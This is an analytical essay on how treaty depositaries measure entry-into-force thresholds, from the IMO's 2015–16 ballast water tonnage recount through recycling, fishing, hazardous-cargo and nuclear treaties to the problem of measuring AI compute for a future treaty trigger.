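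The treaty text, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *International Convention for the Control and Management of Ships' Ballast Water* (2021), defines gross tonnage by the 1969 formula and a ship as almost anything that floats, but it exempts warships and, in most cases, vessels that never leave one country's waters. The fleet counted towards the threshold therefore differs slightly from the fleet the convention regulates. For example, a domestic ferry may add to its flag State's share without ever needing a treatment system.

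### Three deposits and a recount

Morocco, Indonesia and Ghana deposited their instruments in November 2015, while governments were in London for the IMO Assembly. Seatrade Maritime News reported at the time that about 44 countries, with about 32.8 per cent of the world fleet, had joined before Indonesia. The requirement of 30 States had therefore been met. The American Bureau of Shipping, which surveys and certifies ships, listed 47 countries in a notice (ABS, 2015). They included the large registers of Liberia and the Marshall Islands, as well as landlocked Mongolia and Switzerland, but not Panama, China, Singapore or Greece.

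Indonesia deposited its instrument on 24 November. IMO Secretary-General Koji Sekimizu announced that the convention might now have enough tonnage. An IMO spokesperson told Seatrade Maritime News that staff were checking the size of Indonesia's fleet and would have a result later that week. The IMO's website then showed the 47 States with 34.07 per cent of world tonnage, based on 2014 data.

On 16 December IMO sent its members the 2015 tonnages used to calculate their dues. These suggested that the States had passed 35 per cent "by a very small margin", as IMO put it. Industry sources told Seatrade Maritime News (2015) that the margin was as low as 0.02 or 0.03 per cent. Even 0.03 per cent of the larger world fleet of 2025 is only about 500,000 gross tonnage, or roughly two of the largest container ships.

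Some of the December figures were unverified, and the IMO knew that some Parties' fleets had grown since June while others had shrunk. Sekimizu did not announce a date for entry into force, and asked the IMO's data supplier, IHS Maritime & Trade, to fully verify the tonnage "as at the time of the deposits". The law firm Ashfords (2016) called the review unprecedented.

In January 2016 the IMO announced in *Insufficient tonnage to trigger entry into force despite recent ratifications* that the 47 fleets made up "at most" 34.56 per cent of world tonnage. The check would take up to three more weeks, but the threshold had clearly been missed. Maritime Professional's *BWM Convention* (2016) reprinted the notice on 17 January. The final figure, 34.35 per cent, came later. Ashfords dates it to 12 January, but the order of the IMO's announcements rules that out, and the firm may have confused the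 two.

### Why the four counts differed

All four counts covered the same 47 States.

| Figures used | Share of world tonnage (per cent) | Compared with 35 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 data, on the IMO's website in November 2015 | 34.07 | 0.93 short |
| 2015 figures for members' dues, partly unverified | about 35.02 or 35.03, from industry sources | just above |
| Unfinished verification, January 2016 | at most 34.56 | at least 0.44 short |
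| Verified figures as of 31 December 2015 | 34.35 | 0.65 short |

Part of the difference arose because owners built, scrapped and reflagged ships, which raised the 47 States' share by 0.28 percentage points between the 2014 data and the verified figures for the end of 2015.

The December figures, which describe fleets on 30 June 2015, do not fit that pattern. If they are right, the 47 States' combined share of world tonnage rose by almost one percentage point in the first half of the year and fell by two thirds of a point in the second. Such a reversal is possible, but errors in the unverified data are a much more likely explanation.

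An error of about 2 per cent would have been enough, whether the 47 fleets were recorded as too large, the world total as too small, or some combination of the two. The IMO's announcements do not identify the fleets that IHS corrected or explain why the January figure was a maximum, though IHS had probably counted doubtful tonnage in the States' favour.

The more recent figures created doubt about whether the convention had met its 35 per cent threshold. The IMO could have avoided this by keeping to its usual year-end figures, the latest of which, on 24 November 2015, put the share at 34.07 per cent. But if the 47 fleets had grown past 35 per cent during the year, using the year-end figures would have kept the convention waiting for another State even though its members already had enough ships. Sekimizu's recount took longer than relying on either set of figures, but it prevented him from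 announcing a date that he would soon have had to withdraw.

### Tonnage on which date?

Sekimizu had asked for tonnage at the time of the deposits. The final announcement, reprinted in ECO Magazine's *IMO*, gave the verified figures as of 31 December 2015, more than five weeks after Indonesia's deposit.

Article 18 supports measuring fleets on the date of deposit, because the twelve months before entry into force start on the date on which States with the necessary fleets "have deposited" their instruments. Year-end figures include ships that changed flag in December.

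The choice of counting date could have decided the result if the count had been closer. Suppose the 47 States had held 35.01 per cent on 24 November and 34.99 per cent on 31 December. A count at the deposit would have brought the convention into force in November 2016 despite the later fall, because the condition only has to be met once. With a count at the end of the year, entry into force would have had to wait for another State to join.

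The actual figures make this argument unlikely. The threshold could have been met on 24 November only if the States' share had then fallen by 0.65 percentage points in 37 days, after rising by only 0.28 over the whole year. The IMO had also announced in January that the November ratifications "did not trigger" entry into force, so IHS may have checked both dates. The result was almost certainly right, but the IMO did not explain why it had changed the date.

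ABS was unsure whether, if the check found that the States had reached 35 per cent, the IMO would count the twelve months to entry into force from 24 November 2015, the date of Indonesia's deposit. The IMO later gave 24 November 2016 as the possible date of entry into force, which implies that it would have counted from the deposit.

The Convention's text supports the IMO because, as with the Paris Agreement, a late finding does not move the start of the twelve-month period before entry into force. If the IMO had finished its check in early February and found the threshold met, shipowners would have had less than ten months' notice instead of twelve.

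That answer works only if a deposit takes the share past 35 per cent. Suppose ships changing flag had raised the States' share from 34.9 per cent on 24 November to 35.1 per cent on 31 December. The States would have passed the threshold on some day in between, but nobody could have identified which one. Article 18 doesn't provide for this case, and the IMO did not have to face it in January 2016.

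### What shipowners could not plan

For several weeks, shipowners did not know whether the convention would bind them from 24 November 2016. This mattered even to owners whose flag State had not joined, because parties must apply the rules to those States' ships as far as necessary to give them no more favourable treatment than parties' ships. A Panamanian ship calling at Rotterdam could therefore have expected an inspection.

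The deadlines for installing equipment were also unclear. The convention's original schedule set them by a ship's age and the size of its ballast tanks. According to ABS, a ship built before 2009 with tanks of 1,500 to 5,000 cubic metres had to meet the biological standard, which limits the organisms in discharged water, at its first intermediate or renewal survey after its 2014 anniversary. For some ships, that survey would have taken place before the convention was in force.

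In 2013 the IMO Assembly had recommended a more lenient schedule, under which existing ships would comply at the first renewal survey for their oil pollution certificate after entry into force, and new ships on delivery. But governments could not formally amend a convention that was not yet in force. ABS warned that the Marine Environment Protection Committee might have to move quickly in April 2016 to have amendments ready, and that otherwise the ratifying States would have to decide which schedule to use. An owner trading between several of these States could have faced both schedules.

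Under the recommended schedule, the convention's start date could shift a ship's deadline for installing a treatment system by years. The deadline depended on when the ship renewed its oil pollution certificate, which lasts up to five years. Suppose a certificate was due for renewal in March 2017. If the convention had started in November 2016, the owner would have needed a treatment system at that renewal survey. With a start in September 2017, the owner could have waited until about 2022. A few disputed ships in the tonnage count could therefore have changed when thousands of others needed new equipment.

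Buying a treatment system early was also risky. By April 2016 governments had approved 65 systems, but the IMO was still rewriting the guidelines for testing them. It adopted new guidelines later that year and agreed to make them mandatory once the convention was in force. An owner who ordered a system in December 2015 to be safe would have bought one approved under the old guidelines.

In January Lloyd's Register told owners that the convention would not enter into force on 24 November 2016 "as predicted". The IMO still encouraged them to install equipment and prepare their crews. In April InterManager (2016), an association of ship managers, correctly predicted that the threshold would be met that year and the convention would enter into force in 2017.

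### Panama objects to monthly checks

By 18 April 2016 two more States had joined, and the share stood at 34.79 per cent, according to IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on its Sixty-Ninth Session* (2016). The Secretariat had started verifying tonnage monthly instead of twice a year. Panama's delegation questioned this change and said it would take the matter to the IMO Council, the elected body of member States that supervises IMO's work.

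The report does not give Panama's reasons, but the frequency of tonnage checks mattered because the convention was only 0.21 points short. Panama had about 18 per cent of world tonnage, so 0.21 points was little more than 1 per cent of its fleet. If owners had moved that much tonnage from Panama to Liberia or the Marshall Islands, both of which had joined, the contracting States' share would have reached 35 per cent. With monthly checks, the Secretariat might have discovered this within weeks and had to decide whether the twelve-month period before entry into force had started, even though no State had deposited a new instrument.

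The Council answered in July that the Secretary-General "shall continue the practice" of recalculating all contracting States' tonnage only when he receives a new instrument, according to IMO's *Summary of Decisions* (2016). The Secretariat would try to use the most current and accurate data available. The Council also noted that a treaty's contracting States or the relevant committees might want to return to the subject.

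This decision largely removes the problem ABS had raised. If the Secretary-General recalculates only when an instrument arrives, a treaty can pass its threshold only on the date of a deposit, so the waiting period always has a known first day. The drawback, which the Council accepted in return for certainty, is that a treaty may have to wait for another State to join even after its existing members have acquired enough ships.

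The Council's power to settle the point is less clear for the ballast water convention. Article 18 could mean that the twelve months begin as soon as the States that have joined hold 35 per cent, even if no other State has just joined. Some Council members had not joined the convention, and the Council's interpretation did not formally bind the States that had. The reference to the contracting States suggests that the Council knew this. However, no contracting State seems to have challenged the rule, and a depositary could reasonably follow it.

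The Council left much of the method undecided, including who would supply the data, whether to use the date of deposit or the end of the year, and whether to require verification when the result was close. It asked the Secretary-General for a paper on how the Secretariat had been calculating tonnage, so that it could make "an informed decision" at its next session. InterManager's *IMO Council, 117th Session* (2016), a selective summary of that session, covers the status of several conventions but does not mention the paper.

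The Council took up tonnage calculations again in 2025, this time for members' dues. IMO's *Council, 134th session (C 134), 7 to 11 July 2025* (2025) describes a draft resolution to make that calculation more precise. In November, according to IMO's *Council, 135th session (C 135), 19 to 21 November, 2025* (2025), the Council approved drafts for the Assembly to consider on tonnage assessment and on dividing the IMO's expenses. Neither summary mentions a new rule for treaty thresholds, so the 2016 decision appears to be the only procedural change that followed the recount.

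### Finland's 0.14 per cent

Finland deposited its instrument on 8 September 2016, and the IMO announced the same day that the convention would enter into force on 8 September 2017. The day before the deposit, officials had suggested that Finland would take the convention past its threshold, so the Secretariat had evidently done the calculation in advance. The announced share was 35.1441 per cent, held by 52 States.

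Giving the percentage to four decimal places suggests more accuracy than the data had. One ten-thousandth of a percentage point is less than 2,000 gross tonnage, the size of a small coastal ship, and the IMO's partly unverified figures had been wrong by about two thirds of a point nine months earlier. The Secretariat had been checking fleets more often since then, which is a better reason to trust the result than the number of decimal places.

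The share reported before Finland joined does not match the IMO's announcement. Splash247's *Finland signs Ballast Water Management Convention, will enter into force in 2017* (2016) reported 50 States with 34.87 per cent and put Finland's share at 0.14 per cent. These add up to 35.01 per cent, 0.13 points below the IMO's total. The number of States doesn't match either, since Finland would have been the 51st. Splash247 may have used a list that was one State out of date.

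Neither the IMO nor Splash247 explained the gap. The missing State could account for some of it. Another possible explanation is the Council's July rule, under which the Secretariat would have recalculated every member's tonnage when Finland's instrument arrived. The earlier figure would have been based on older data.

Subtracting Finland's 0.14 per cent from the IMO's total leaves about 35.004 per cent for the other 51 States. Finland's share is a rounded figure from a trade publication, so the others' true share could have been slightly below 35 per cent. But the convention may well have had enough tonnage shortly before Finland joined. Under the Council's rule, reaching the threshold earlier had no legal effect, and the twelve months ran from Finland's deposit. On the other reading of Article 18, the twelve months had already begun on an unrecorded date.

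Panama joined on 19 October 2016, raising the total to 53.28 per cent, held by 53 States, according to IMO. Panama accounted for 18.02 points, so the other 52 States held 35.26 per cent. That was about 0.12 points more than when Finland joined, although no other State had joined in between. A change of that size in six weeks makes it more plausible that new data explain most of the gap in September.

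Panama's accession in October also limited the effect of any mistake in the count made when Finland joined. If verified figures had later shown that the States were still below 35 per cent on 8 September 2016, Panama would have taken them past it, and the convention would have entered into force 41 days later than announced.

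## How do treaties count a resource that has no ready-made statistic?

A commercial compiler was counting the world's ships long before any treaty needed the total, but nobody publishes a comparable figure for a country's capacity to scrap ships, the number of its fishing vessels on the high seas, or the hazardous cargo its companies receive. Treaties with thresholds based on such resources have relied on formulas, government declarations, or a list that an agency keeps. The Montreal Protocol set its threshold without stating a method for calculating it.

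### A threshold that rises as fleets join

The Hong Kong Convention of 2009 sets safety and environmental rules for scrapping ships, which the IMO calls recycling. Article 17, reprinted in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, brings it into force 24 months after the States that have joined meet three conditions:

- there are at least 15 of them;
- their merchant fleets make up at least 40 per cent of the gross tonnage of the world's merchant shipping;
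- their "combined maximum annual ship recycling volume" over the preceding ten years is at least 3 per cent of the gross tonnage of their own fleets.

The recycling condition presumably exists so that shipowners are not bound before the treaty covers enough recycling yards to take their ships. Most thresholds divide by a total that stays the same whoever joins, so another ratification can't make them harder to meet, but this one divides by the combined fleet of the States that have joined. A flag State that joins with 100 million gross tonnage of shipping and no yards therefore raises the recycling volume the group needs by three million gross tonnage and adds nothing to the numerator.

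The Secretariat's figures in IMO's *Calculation of recycling capacity for meeting the entry-into-force conditions* (2021) show how much this can matter. In September 2021 the convention had 17 members, including India, Türkiye and Panama. The first row of the table gives the position of those 17 members, and the other rows are hypothetical. Volumes are in millions of gross tonnage.

| Members | Combined fleet | Recycling needed | Recycling held | Held, as a percentage of fleet |
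|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 17 States | 426.9 | 12.8 | 14.0 | 3.27 |
| The 17 and a fleet of 38.1 million without yards | 465.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 3.00 |
| The 17 and enough fleets without yards to reach 40 per cent of world tonnage | 573.6 | 17.2 | 14.0 | 2.43 |
| The same fleets, with Bangladesh's yards | 573.6 | 17.2 | 22.8 | 3.97 |

The 17 States satisfied the recycling condition but had only 29.77 per cent of world tonnage. If flag States without recycling yards had joined to make up the missing tonnage, the group would have met the tonnage condition but failed the recycling one. All three conditions must hold on the same date, so an accession could have moved the convention further from entry into force.

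Growth in world shipping also raised the requirement. A group with exactly 40 per cent of world tonnage needed a recycling volume of 12.5 million gross tonnage on 2011 fleet figures and 17.2 million on 2020 figures. In *Calculation of recycling capacity for meeting the entry into force conditions* (2014), the IMO Secretariat found that India and Türkiye together would satisfy the recycling condition. Their combined volume was about 13.75 million, against 13.47 million needed. The next year's fleet figures raised the requirement to 14.00 million, which the two countries would not have met.

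### How the IMO measures recycling

The words "combined maximum annual" could mean either the members' highest total in a single year or the sum of each member's own highest year. The conference that adopted the convention in May 2009 asked the IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee to work out a procedure, taking a Japanese proposal into account. The committee did so in July with resolution MEPC.178(59), IMO's *Calculation of Recycling Capacity for Meeting the Entry-into-Force Conditions* (2009). The Secretary-General takes the highest annual tonnage scrapped in each contracting State over the preceding ten years and adds these figures together. Under the resolution, the figures come from the table of "disposals by country of breaking" in *World Casualty Statistics*, an annual publication of Lloyd's Register-Fairplay.

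The two meanings give almost the same answer because five countries (India, Bangladesh, China, Pakistan and Türkiye) account for about 97 per cent of the tonnage scrapped worldwide, and 2012 was the best year for all five between 2006 and 2015, according to IMO's *Condition for Entry into Force of the Hong Kong Convention*. The committee's choice of a best year over an average made a bigger difference. Yards worldwide scrapped 21.8 million gross tonnage in 2015, but countries' best years add up to 37.5 million. The Secretariat treats a State's best year as its present capacity, which may overstate that capacity if some of its yards have closed since.

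The resolution recognises that the Secretary-General, as depositary, decides whether the conditions are met, and only "invites" him to use the method. That wording proved useful when IHS Fairplay, which became the publisher in 2009, stopped printing the volume in 2012 and the Secretariat continued with the company's online data. If the convention itself had named the printed table, a State might have argued that the source no longer existed. A government that doubts the recycling total recorded for it can send the company a list of the ships scrapped that year, and the company has offered to check its records against the list.

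### The count on 26 June 2023

Bangladesh and Liberia deposited their instruments in London on the same day. According to IMO (2023), the convention then had 22 members with about 45.81 per cent of world tonnage and a combined recycling volume of 23,848,453 gross tonnage. That volume was 3.31 per cent of the members' combined fleet, about a tenth more than the convention requires. The IMO instead described it as "3.31% of the required recycling volume", which would have meant that the members fell far short of the condition.

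Neither State's accession would have been enough alone. Without Liberia, the others had less than 40 per cent of world tonnage. Without Bangladesh, whose yards recycled 8.8 million gross tonnage in their best year to 2015, the members' recycling volume would have been about 2.1 per cent of their fleet. Liberia's large register had made Bangladesh's yards more necessary by enlarging that fleet.

Recycling volume exceeded the threshold by about 2.2 million gross tonnage, a margin that may have depended on which ten years the Secretariat used. Its 2014 and 2021 notes used data up to the last full calendar year, which in June 2023 would have meant 2013 to 2022. But the Secretariat probably used 2012 to 2021, because the announced total is hard to explain without 2012. India scrapped 12.2 million gross tonnage that year, and no more than 8.5 million in any other year from 2006 to 2015. The highest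 annual totals for India, Bangladesh and Türkiye between 2013 and 2015 add up to only 17.0 million. The Secretariat had used older recycling data at least once before, in a note that combined fleet figures for 2016 with recycling figures that stopped at 2015.

If 2012 had fallen outside the period and India's best year had been 2013, at 8.1 million, the total would have been at most 19.7 million. That is 2.7 per cent of the members' fleet, which is below the threshold. India would have had to scrap about ten million in a single year between 2016 and 2022 to reach it. That is possible but unlikely, since India scrapped 4.6 million in 2015.

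The convention might then have had to wait for Pakistan, which joined later, as did the Marshall Islands. Pakistan's yards would have taken the 22 States well past 3 per cent. But if the Marshall Islands had joined first, its fleet would have raised the recycling needed to about 27 million, and the group would have fallen short even with Pakistan.

No State seems to have raised the question of the ten years. Within two weeks, the committee noted that the conditions had been met (ABS, *News Brief MEPC 80*, 2023). The convention entered into force on 26 June 2025 with 24 Parties and 57.15 per cent of world tonnage (IMO, 2025).

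### Fishing vessels that governments declare

The 2012 Cape Town Agreement sets safety standards for fishing vessels at least 24 metres long. Under Article 4, in the official text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it enters into force 12 months after at least 22 States have joined and their combined fleets include at least 3,600 such vessels "operating on the high seas".

No register could have supplied the number of vessels fishing on the high seas. IMO's *2012 Cape Town Agreement to enhance fishing safety* reports that the ship database IMO uses contained about 24,000 fishing and related vessels, but puts the number of fishing vessels of 24 metres worldwide at more than 64,000. A later IMO announcement (2026), citing data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives more than 45,000. Because these estimates differ so much, a percentage threshold would have been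 hard to apply, whereas a fixed number of vessels needs no world total. However, none of these sources would have settled which vessels fish on the high seas, and a vessel can move between national waters and the high seas from one season to the next.

The IMO therefore relies on the numbers that flag States declare. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How the Cape Town Agreement Can Improve Commercial Fishing Safety* (2022), a guide by an American organisation that campaigned for the Agreement, calls the declaration "purely an administrative formality" for entry into force. According to the guide, the threshold is meant to ensure that fishing nations are adequately represented, and governments can ask the IMO how to calculate their number. It also invites them to declare vessels of 100 gross tonnage or more. This differs from the test in Article 4, because a vessel of 100 gross tonnage may be shorter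 than 24 metres. Where the Agreement lets governments use tonnage in place of length, it treats 300 gross tonnage as equivalent to 24 metres.

The count stood at 23 States and 2,935 vessels before the last few accessions. Argentina's accession on 24 February 2026 raised the count to 28 States and 3,754 vessels, 154 vessels more than required. ABS's *Cape Town Agreement* (2026) reports that the IMO issued a circular the same day announcing that the Agreement would enter into force on 24 February 2027.

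The margin of 154 vessels is about 4 per cent. If one in every 24 declared vessels was too short or never left national waters, the States had not reached 3,600. Nobody appears to have argued that this happened, and Article 4 doesn't provide for an outside check. The number a State declares does not affect its obligations once the Agreement is in force, so a government that wanted the Agreement in force had some reason to count generously. A State that declared nothing would presumably have counted towards the 22 States without adding any vessels.

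Relying on declared numbers was still defensible. Two earlier treaties on the same subject, from 1977 and 1993, never entered into force, and a strict audit of fishing fleets might have delayed this one too. If a few dozen small vessels were wrongly counted, the Agreement will have entered into force somewhat early for 28 States that had all chosen to join.

### Hazardous cargo: no report, no ratification

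The 2010 HNS Protocol (for "hazardous and noxious substances") amends a 1996 convention on accidents involving chemicals, gas and other dangerous cargo at sea. Shipowners will be liable first, and a fund paid for by the companies that receive such cargo will cover further damage up to a limit. The fund has separate accounts for oil, liquefied natural gas and liquefied petroleum gas, and a general account for most other hazardous substances.

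Article 21 requires at least 12 States, four of them with at least two million gross tonnage each. It also requires the IMO's Secretary-General to have "received information" that companies in those States took in at least 40 million tonnes of general-account cargo during the preceding calendar year. The cargo condition therefore depends on the reports that have reached him as well as on the amount of cargo.

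Under Article 20, a State must send its figures for the preceding year with its instrument, or the instrument "shall not be accepted by the Secretary-General", as reprinted by i-law. IMO's reporting form, *Report on Receipts of HNS Contributing Cargo* (2022), repeats the warning. The State must then report every year until the Protocol enters into force. If it misses a year, it is temporarily suspended from being a contracting State until it sends the data, so it stops counting towards the 12 States required.

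The Protocol's rules are strict because of experience with the 1996 convention. By December 2013, 14 States had joined that convention, two more than it needed, but it was not in force, according to IAPH (2013), the international association of ports. Missing cargo reports were one of the main obstacles. Under the Protocol, a government must get the figures from its importers before it joins, which is more work at the start. IMO (2014) issued non-binding guidelines to help governments collect them.

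### The last reports of May 2026

On 14 April 2026 Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden deposited their instruments together. IMO's *Ratification by Germany, acceptance by the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2026) lists the data they enclosed, which total 27,843,245 tonnes of general-account cargo for 2025. The Protocol now had 12 States, nine of them with more than two million gross tonnage each. A footnote gives S&P Global as the source of the tonnages, as of 31 December 2025, so the IMO was still using year-end fleet figures for spring deposits.

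The eight earlier members had reported more than 22 million tonnes for 2024, according to IMO (2026). Adding the new members' figures would have taken the total past 40 million immediately. But the Protocol requires every State's figures to be for the same preceding year, and the eight had until 31 May to report on 2025.

The reports were complete by 29 May. IMO's *Fulfilment of requirements for the entry into force* (2026), the depositary's circular of 1 June, gave a total of 49,484,117 tonnes and set entry into force for 29 November 2027. These are the general-account figures:

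| State | Tonnes received in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | 11,470,207 |
| Belgium | 9,703,718 |
| Türkiye | 7,632,838 |
| South Africa | 4,739,724 |
| France | 3,828,298 |
| Sweden | 3,645,810 |
| Germany | 3,023,510 |
| Canada | 2,203,227 |
| Norway | 1,896,108 |
| Denmark | 949,272 |
| Estonia | 391,405 |
| Slovakia | 0 |

The margin was almost 9.5 million tonnes, but if either the Netherlands or Belgium had been missing, the other eleven States would have totalled less than 40 million.

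The total may have passed 40 million tonnes before 29 May, since the reports of the four new members, Türkiye and South Africa alone add up to 40.2 million. But the IMO treated the condition as fulfilled only on the day when all twelve States had reported, according to *Status of the HNS Convention and 2010 Protocol* (2026), a page by IOPC Funds, the organisation that runs the existing oil spill funds. The rule on suspension probably explains this. The Protocol had exactly 12 States, so one report missing after the deadline would have left it with 11. Slovakia's report was therefore as necessary as the Netherlands' report of 11.5 million tonnes, even though Slovakia received no general-account cargo.

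Each State reports its own figures, and there is no mention of an audit in the circulars. Belgium's entry for liquefied petroleum gas was zero in April and 2,658,283.6 tonnes in June, so somebody noticed an omission or a mistake within seven weeks. The correction did not affect the threshold, which uses only the general account. Governments have little reason to exaggerate and more reason to under-report, because the same kind of reporting will determine what their importers pay. Under-reporting can only make the threshold harder to reach.

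Finland deposited its instrument on 30 June 2026. The Protocol now has 13 States, so a single suspension would no longer take it below 12.

### Counting reactors that were switched off

The Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, adopted in 1997 under the International Atomic Energy Agency, creates an international fund that adds to national compensation after a nuclear accident. It was to enter into force on the ninetieth day after at least five States with a combined 400,000 "units of installed nuclear capacity" had joined. A unit is one megawatt of a reactor's thermal power, the heat it produces, which is about three times its electrical output.

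The treaty uses the same units to divide the cost of the fund. Most of the money would come from contributions of 300 Special Drawing Rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account) for each unit of capacity. A government that overstated its reactor capacity to help bring the treaty into force would therefore pay more after an accident.

Each State sends a list of its reactors with its instrument. The Agency's Director General, who is the depositary, keeps the combined list up to date and circulates it. Other members have three months to object to an entry, and any disagreement they cannot settle goes to the treaty's dispute procedure. This is a stronger check than the Cape Town Agreement or the HNS Protocol provides. However, the objection period is as long as the treaty's own waiting period, so an objection to the last State's list could have arrived as the treaty was entering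 into force.

Five States had joined by the end of 2014: Argentina, Morocco, Romania, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Their combined nuclear capacity was too small to bring the convention into force. American reactors accounted for roughly 300,000 units and those of Argentina and Romania together for about 10,000, while Morocco and the Emirates had no working power reactors. Japan deposited its instrument on 15 January 2015, and the convention entered into force on 15 April.

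All of Japan's power reactors were idle that January because of the shutdowns after the Fukushima accident of 2011. They still counted, because the convention includes a reactor from the first loading of fuel until its operator has permanently removed all the fuel from the core and stored it safely. Under a test based on electricity generated or reactors in operation, Japan would have added nothing. Japan had 48 reactors that it had not formally retired, with about 42,000 megawatts of electrical capacity, or some 125,000 of the convention's units. That would put the total at roughly 435,000 units, about 9 per cent above the threshold.

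Counting idle reactors fits the treaty's purpose, because a reactor with fuel in it can still have an accident. On a literal reading, the definition would also include the three wrecked reactors at Fukushima, which still contain melted fuel, even though Japan had formally retired them. Together they would add about 6,000 units. The threshold was met by a wide enough margin that the question did not matter, and no State is known to have contested the total.

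### The Montreal Protocol's missing estimate

The Montreal Protocol's threshold was two-thirds of estimated global consumption in 1986. The text did not say who should make the estimate, and the UN Secretary-General relied on information from the parties.

The Protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. It also required each party to report its 1986 figures, or its best estimates, within three months of joining. Most governments joined in the last months of 1988, so for many of them the deadline fell after 1 January 1989, when the Protocol was due to start. Countries outside the Protocol had no duty to report, but their consumption belonged in the denominator, so someone had to estimate it.

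The Montreal Protocol also leaves open whether a tonne of each chemical counts equally toward entry into force. For its limits on consumption, the Protocol multiplies the tonnage of each substance by its power to destroy ozone, so a tonne of halon 1301, used in fire extinguishers, counts as ten tonnes of a common refrigerant. The article on that calculation applies it to the limits and does not mention entry into force. A State with an unusually large share of the world's halon use could therefore have had a higher weight if consumption was measured by ozone damage rather than tonnage.

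None of this affected the outcome, because 29 States and the European Community had joined by 1 January 1989, and estimates at the time gave them a little over 80 per cent of world consumption. The true share would have fallen below two-thirds only if world consumption had been about a fifth higher than estimated, with all of the excess in countries that had not joined. Even if the States had missed the condition on 1 January, the Protocol would still have entered into force ninety days after they met it.

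### Formula, declaration or register?

The Hong Kong Convention's formula is the easiest of the three methods for outsiders to follow. The IMO told governments in its notes, years in advance, which combinations of States would satisfy the recycling condition, and no member could inflate its own figure, because a company compiled it. The formula's weakness is that it omits some details. The resolution settled how to combine the States' best years and which table to use, but left the ten-year period open to more than one reading, and the choice of reading may have decided the date of entry into force.

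A treaty body can also change a formula more easily than governments can amend a treaty. This helps if the publisher of the data disappears, but it is dangerous when a count is close. The IMO's committee adopted its method before the convention had any members, when nobody knew whose accession would be decisive. If it had debated the ten-year period in 2023, every government would have known which answer would delay the convention.

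A declaration is the best source when only the State can get the figures, as with cargo received by private companies. Whether States supply the figures depends heavily on the penalty for omitting them, as the HNS Protocol shows. By refusing incomplete instruments and suspending States that stop reporting, the Protocol makes its members supply data that the 1996 convention never obtained. These rules also make the number of members less certain, because a late form from a State with no cargo can delay everyone else.

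A State's declaration is easier to trust when declaring a higher figure costs it money. Higher figures mean higher payments under the HNS Protocol and the nuclear convention, but a government can declare extra fishing vessels under the Cape Town Agreement at no cost. A treaty that lets States declare figures for free needs some other check, such as a list of named vessels that other States could compare with port records.

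An agency's register works well if the resource consists of a few large objects that change slowly. A State can hardly hide a power reactor, and the reactor's operating licence states its thermal power, so other governments have a real chance of spotting a wrong entry. The nuclear convention's list also starts as a declaration, and the Agency keeps it, circulates it and passes on objections. A register works less well for fishing vessels because they are so numerous and mobile, and the IMO's database contained at most about half of them.

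## What would a depositary have to measure for a compute-weighted trigger?

The nuclear liability convention could count reactors because each reactor's licence states its thermal power. A data centre, the building that houses and cools AI chips, has no comparable document, and no treaty appears to have based its threshold on compute. Before certifying a compute-weighted trigger, a depositary would need to know what to measure, which State each chip counts for and who supplies the totals.

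### Chips, speed or electricity

Drafters could count AI chips, add up the chips' computing speed in a common unit, or measure the electrical power of the data centres. A plain count gives an old chip the same weight as one many times faster. The usual unit of speed is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that publishes much of the public data on AI hardware, uses this unit. Its *FAQ* defines a chip's value in H100e as the number of 8-bit operations the chip can perform per second, divided by the H100's number.

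The choice can reverse the ranking of two countries. These are estimates for one data centre in China and one in Norway, from Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data:

| | Alibaba, Zhangbei (China) | CoreWeave (Norway) |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 213,211 | 20,096 |
| Power of the computing equipment (megawatts) | 169 | 42 |
| Speed (H100e) | 31,885 | 50,773 |

Suppose these sites held all the compute in the two countries, and a treaty between them needed ratification by states with 50 per cent of it. China would have 91 per cent of the chips and 80 per cent of the power, so its ratification would be enough by either measure. In H100e it would have 39 per cent, and Norway alone could bring the treaty into force. China's share is lower in H100e because its site uses H20s, slower chips that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules, while the Norwegian site uses the much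 faster B200.

H100e is also biased, because it measures only arithmetic. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that China has bought about 1.5 million H20s, equal to only 224,000 H100e. But the H20 moves data to and from memory very quickly, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at running finished AI models. H100e would therefore suit a treaty about training models better than one about using them.

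The result also depends on the number format. Chips can process 32-, 16- or 8-bit numbers, and shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compares the large AI systems identified in each country. The American systems totalled 850,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) and the Chinese systems 110,000, a ratio of almost eight to one. Measured in 16-bit operations, the ratio was less than five to one. The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and a chip without an 8-bit mode enters the H100e count at its 16-bit speed. More of the Chinese chips probably lack that mode, which would widen the gap in H100e. A clause that specified only "computing power" would allow either result.

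Power is easier to observe from outside, since cooling units, backup generators and substations are visible in satellite images, but it is a poor guide to computing speed. If Zhangbei's 169 megawatts powered the same kind of chips as the Norwegian site uses, Zhangbei would have about 204,000 H100e instead of 32,000. A clause based on power would also have to specify whether to include cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that a site's total peak power is 1.2 times that of its computing equipment if one of the largest cloud companies runs it, and usually 1.4 times otherwise. Two States with identical computing equipment could therefore differ by a sixth in total power.

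The unit of measurement could determine whether one state can block a treaty's entry into force. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts China's share of world compute at about 5 per cent in H100e but 11.5 per cent in power, because its chips use more electricity for the same work. If a treaty required ratification by states with 90 per cent of world compute, China could block it alone if compute were measured in power, but not if it were measured in H100e.

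### Whose compute is it?

A depositary could credit chips to the State where they stand, or to the home State of the company that owns or rents them. A data centre on the Indonesian island of Batam could count for at least three States. Singapore-based DayOne bought land there in 2021 to build data centres. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026) estimates that the site has 84,000 H100e and cites a report that Oracle, an American cloud company, leases DayOne's buildings in Indonesia.

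| Rule | State credited with the 84,000 H100e |
|---|---|
| Where the chips stand | Indonesia |
| Home State of the buildings' owner | Singapore |
| Home State of the company that leases the buildings | United States |
| Home States of Oracle's cloud customers | Unknown |

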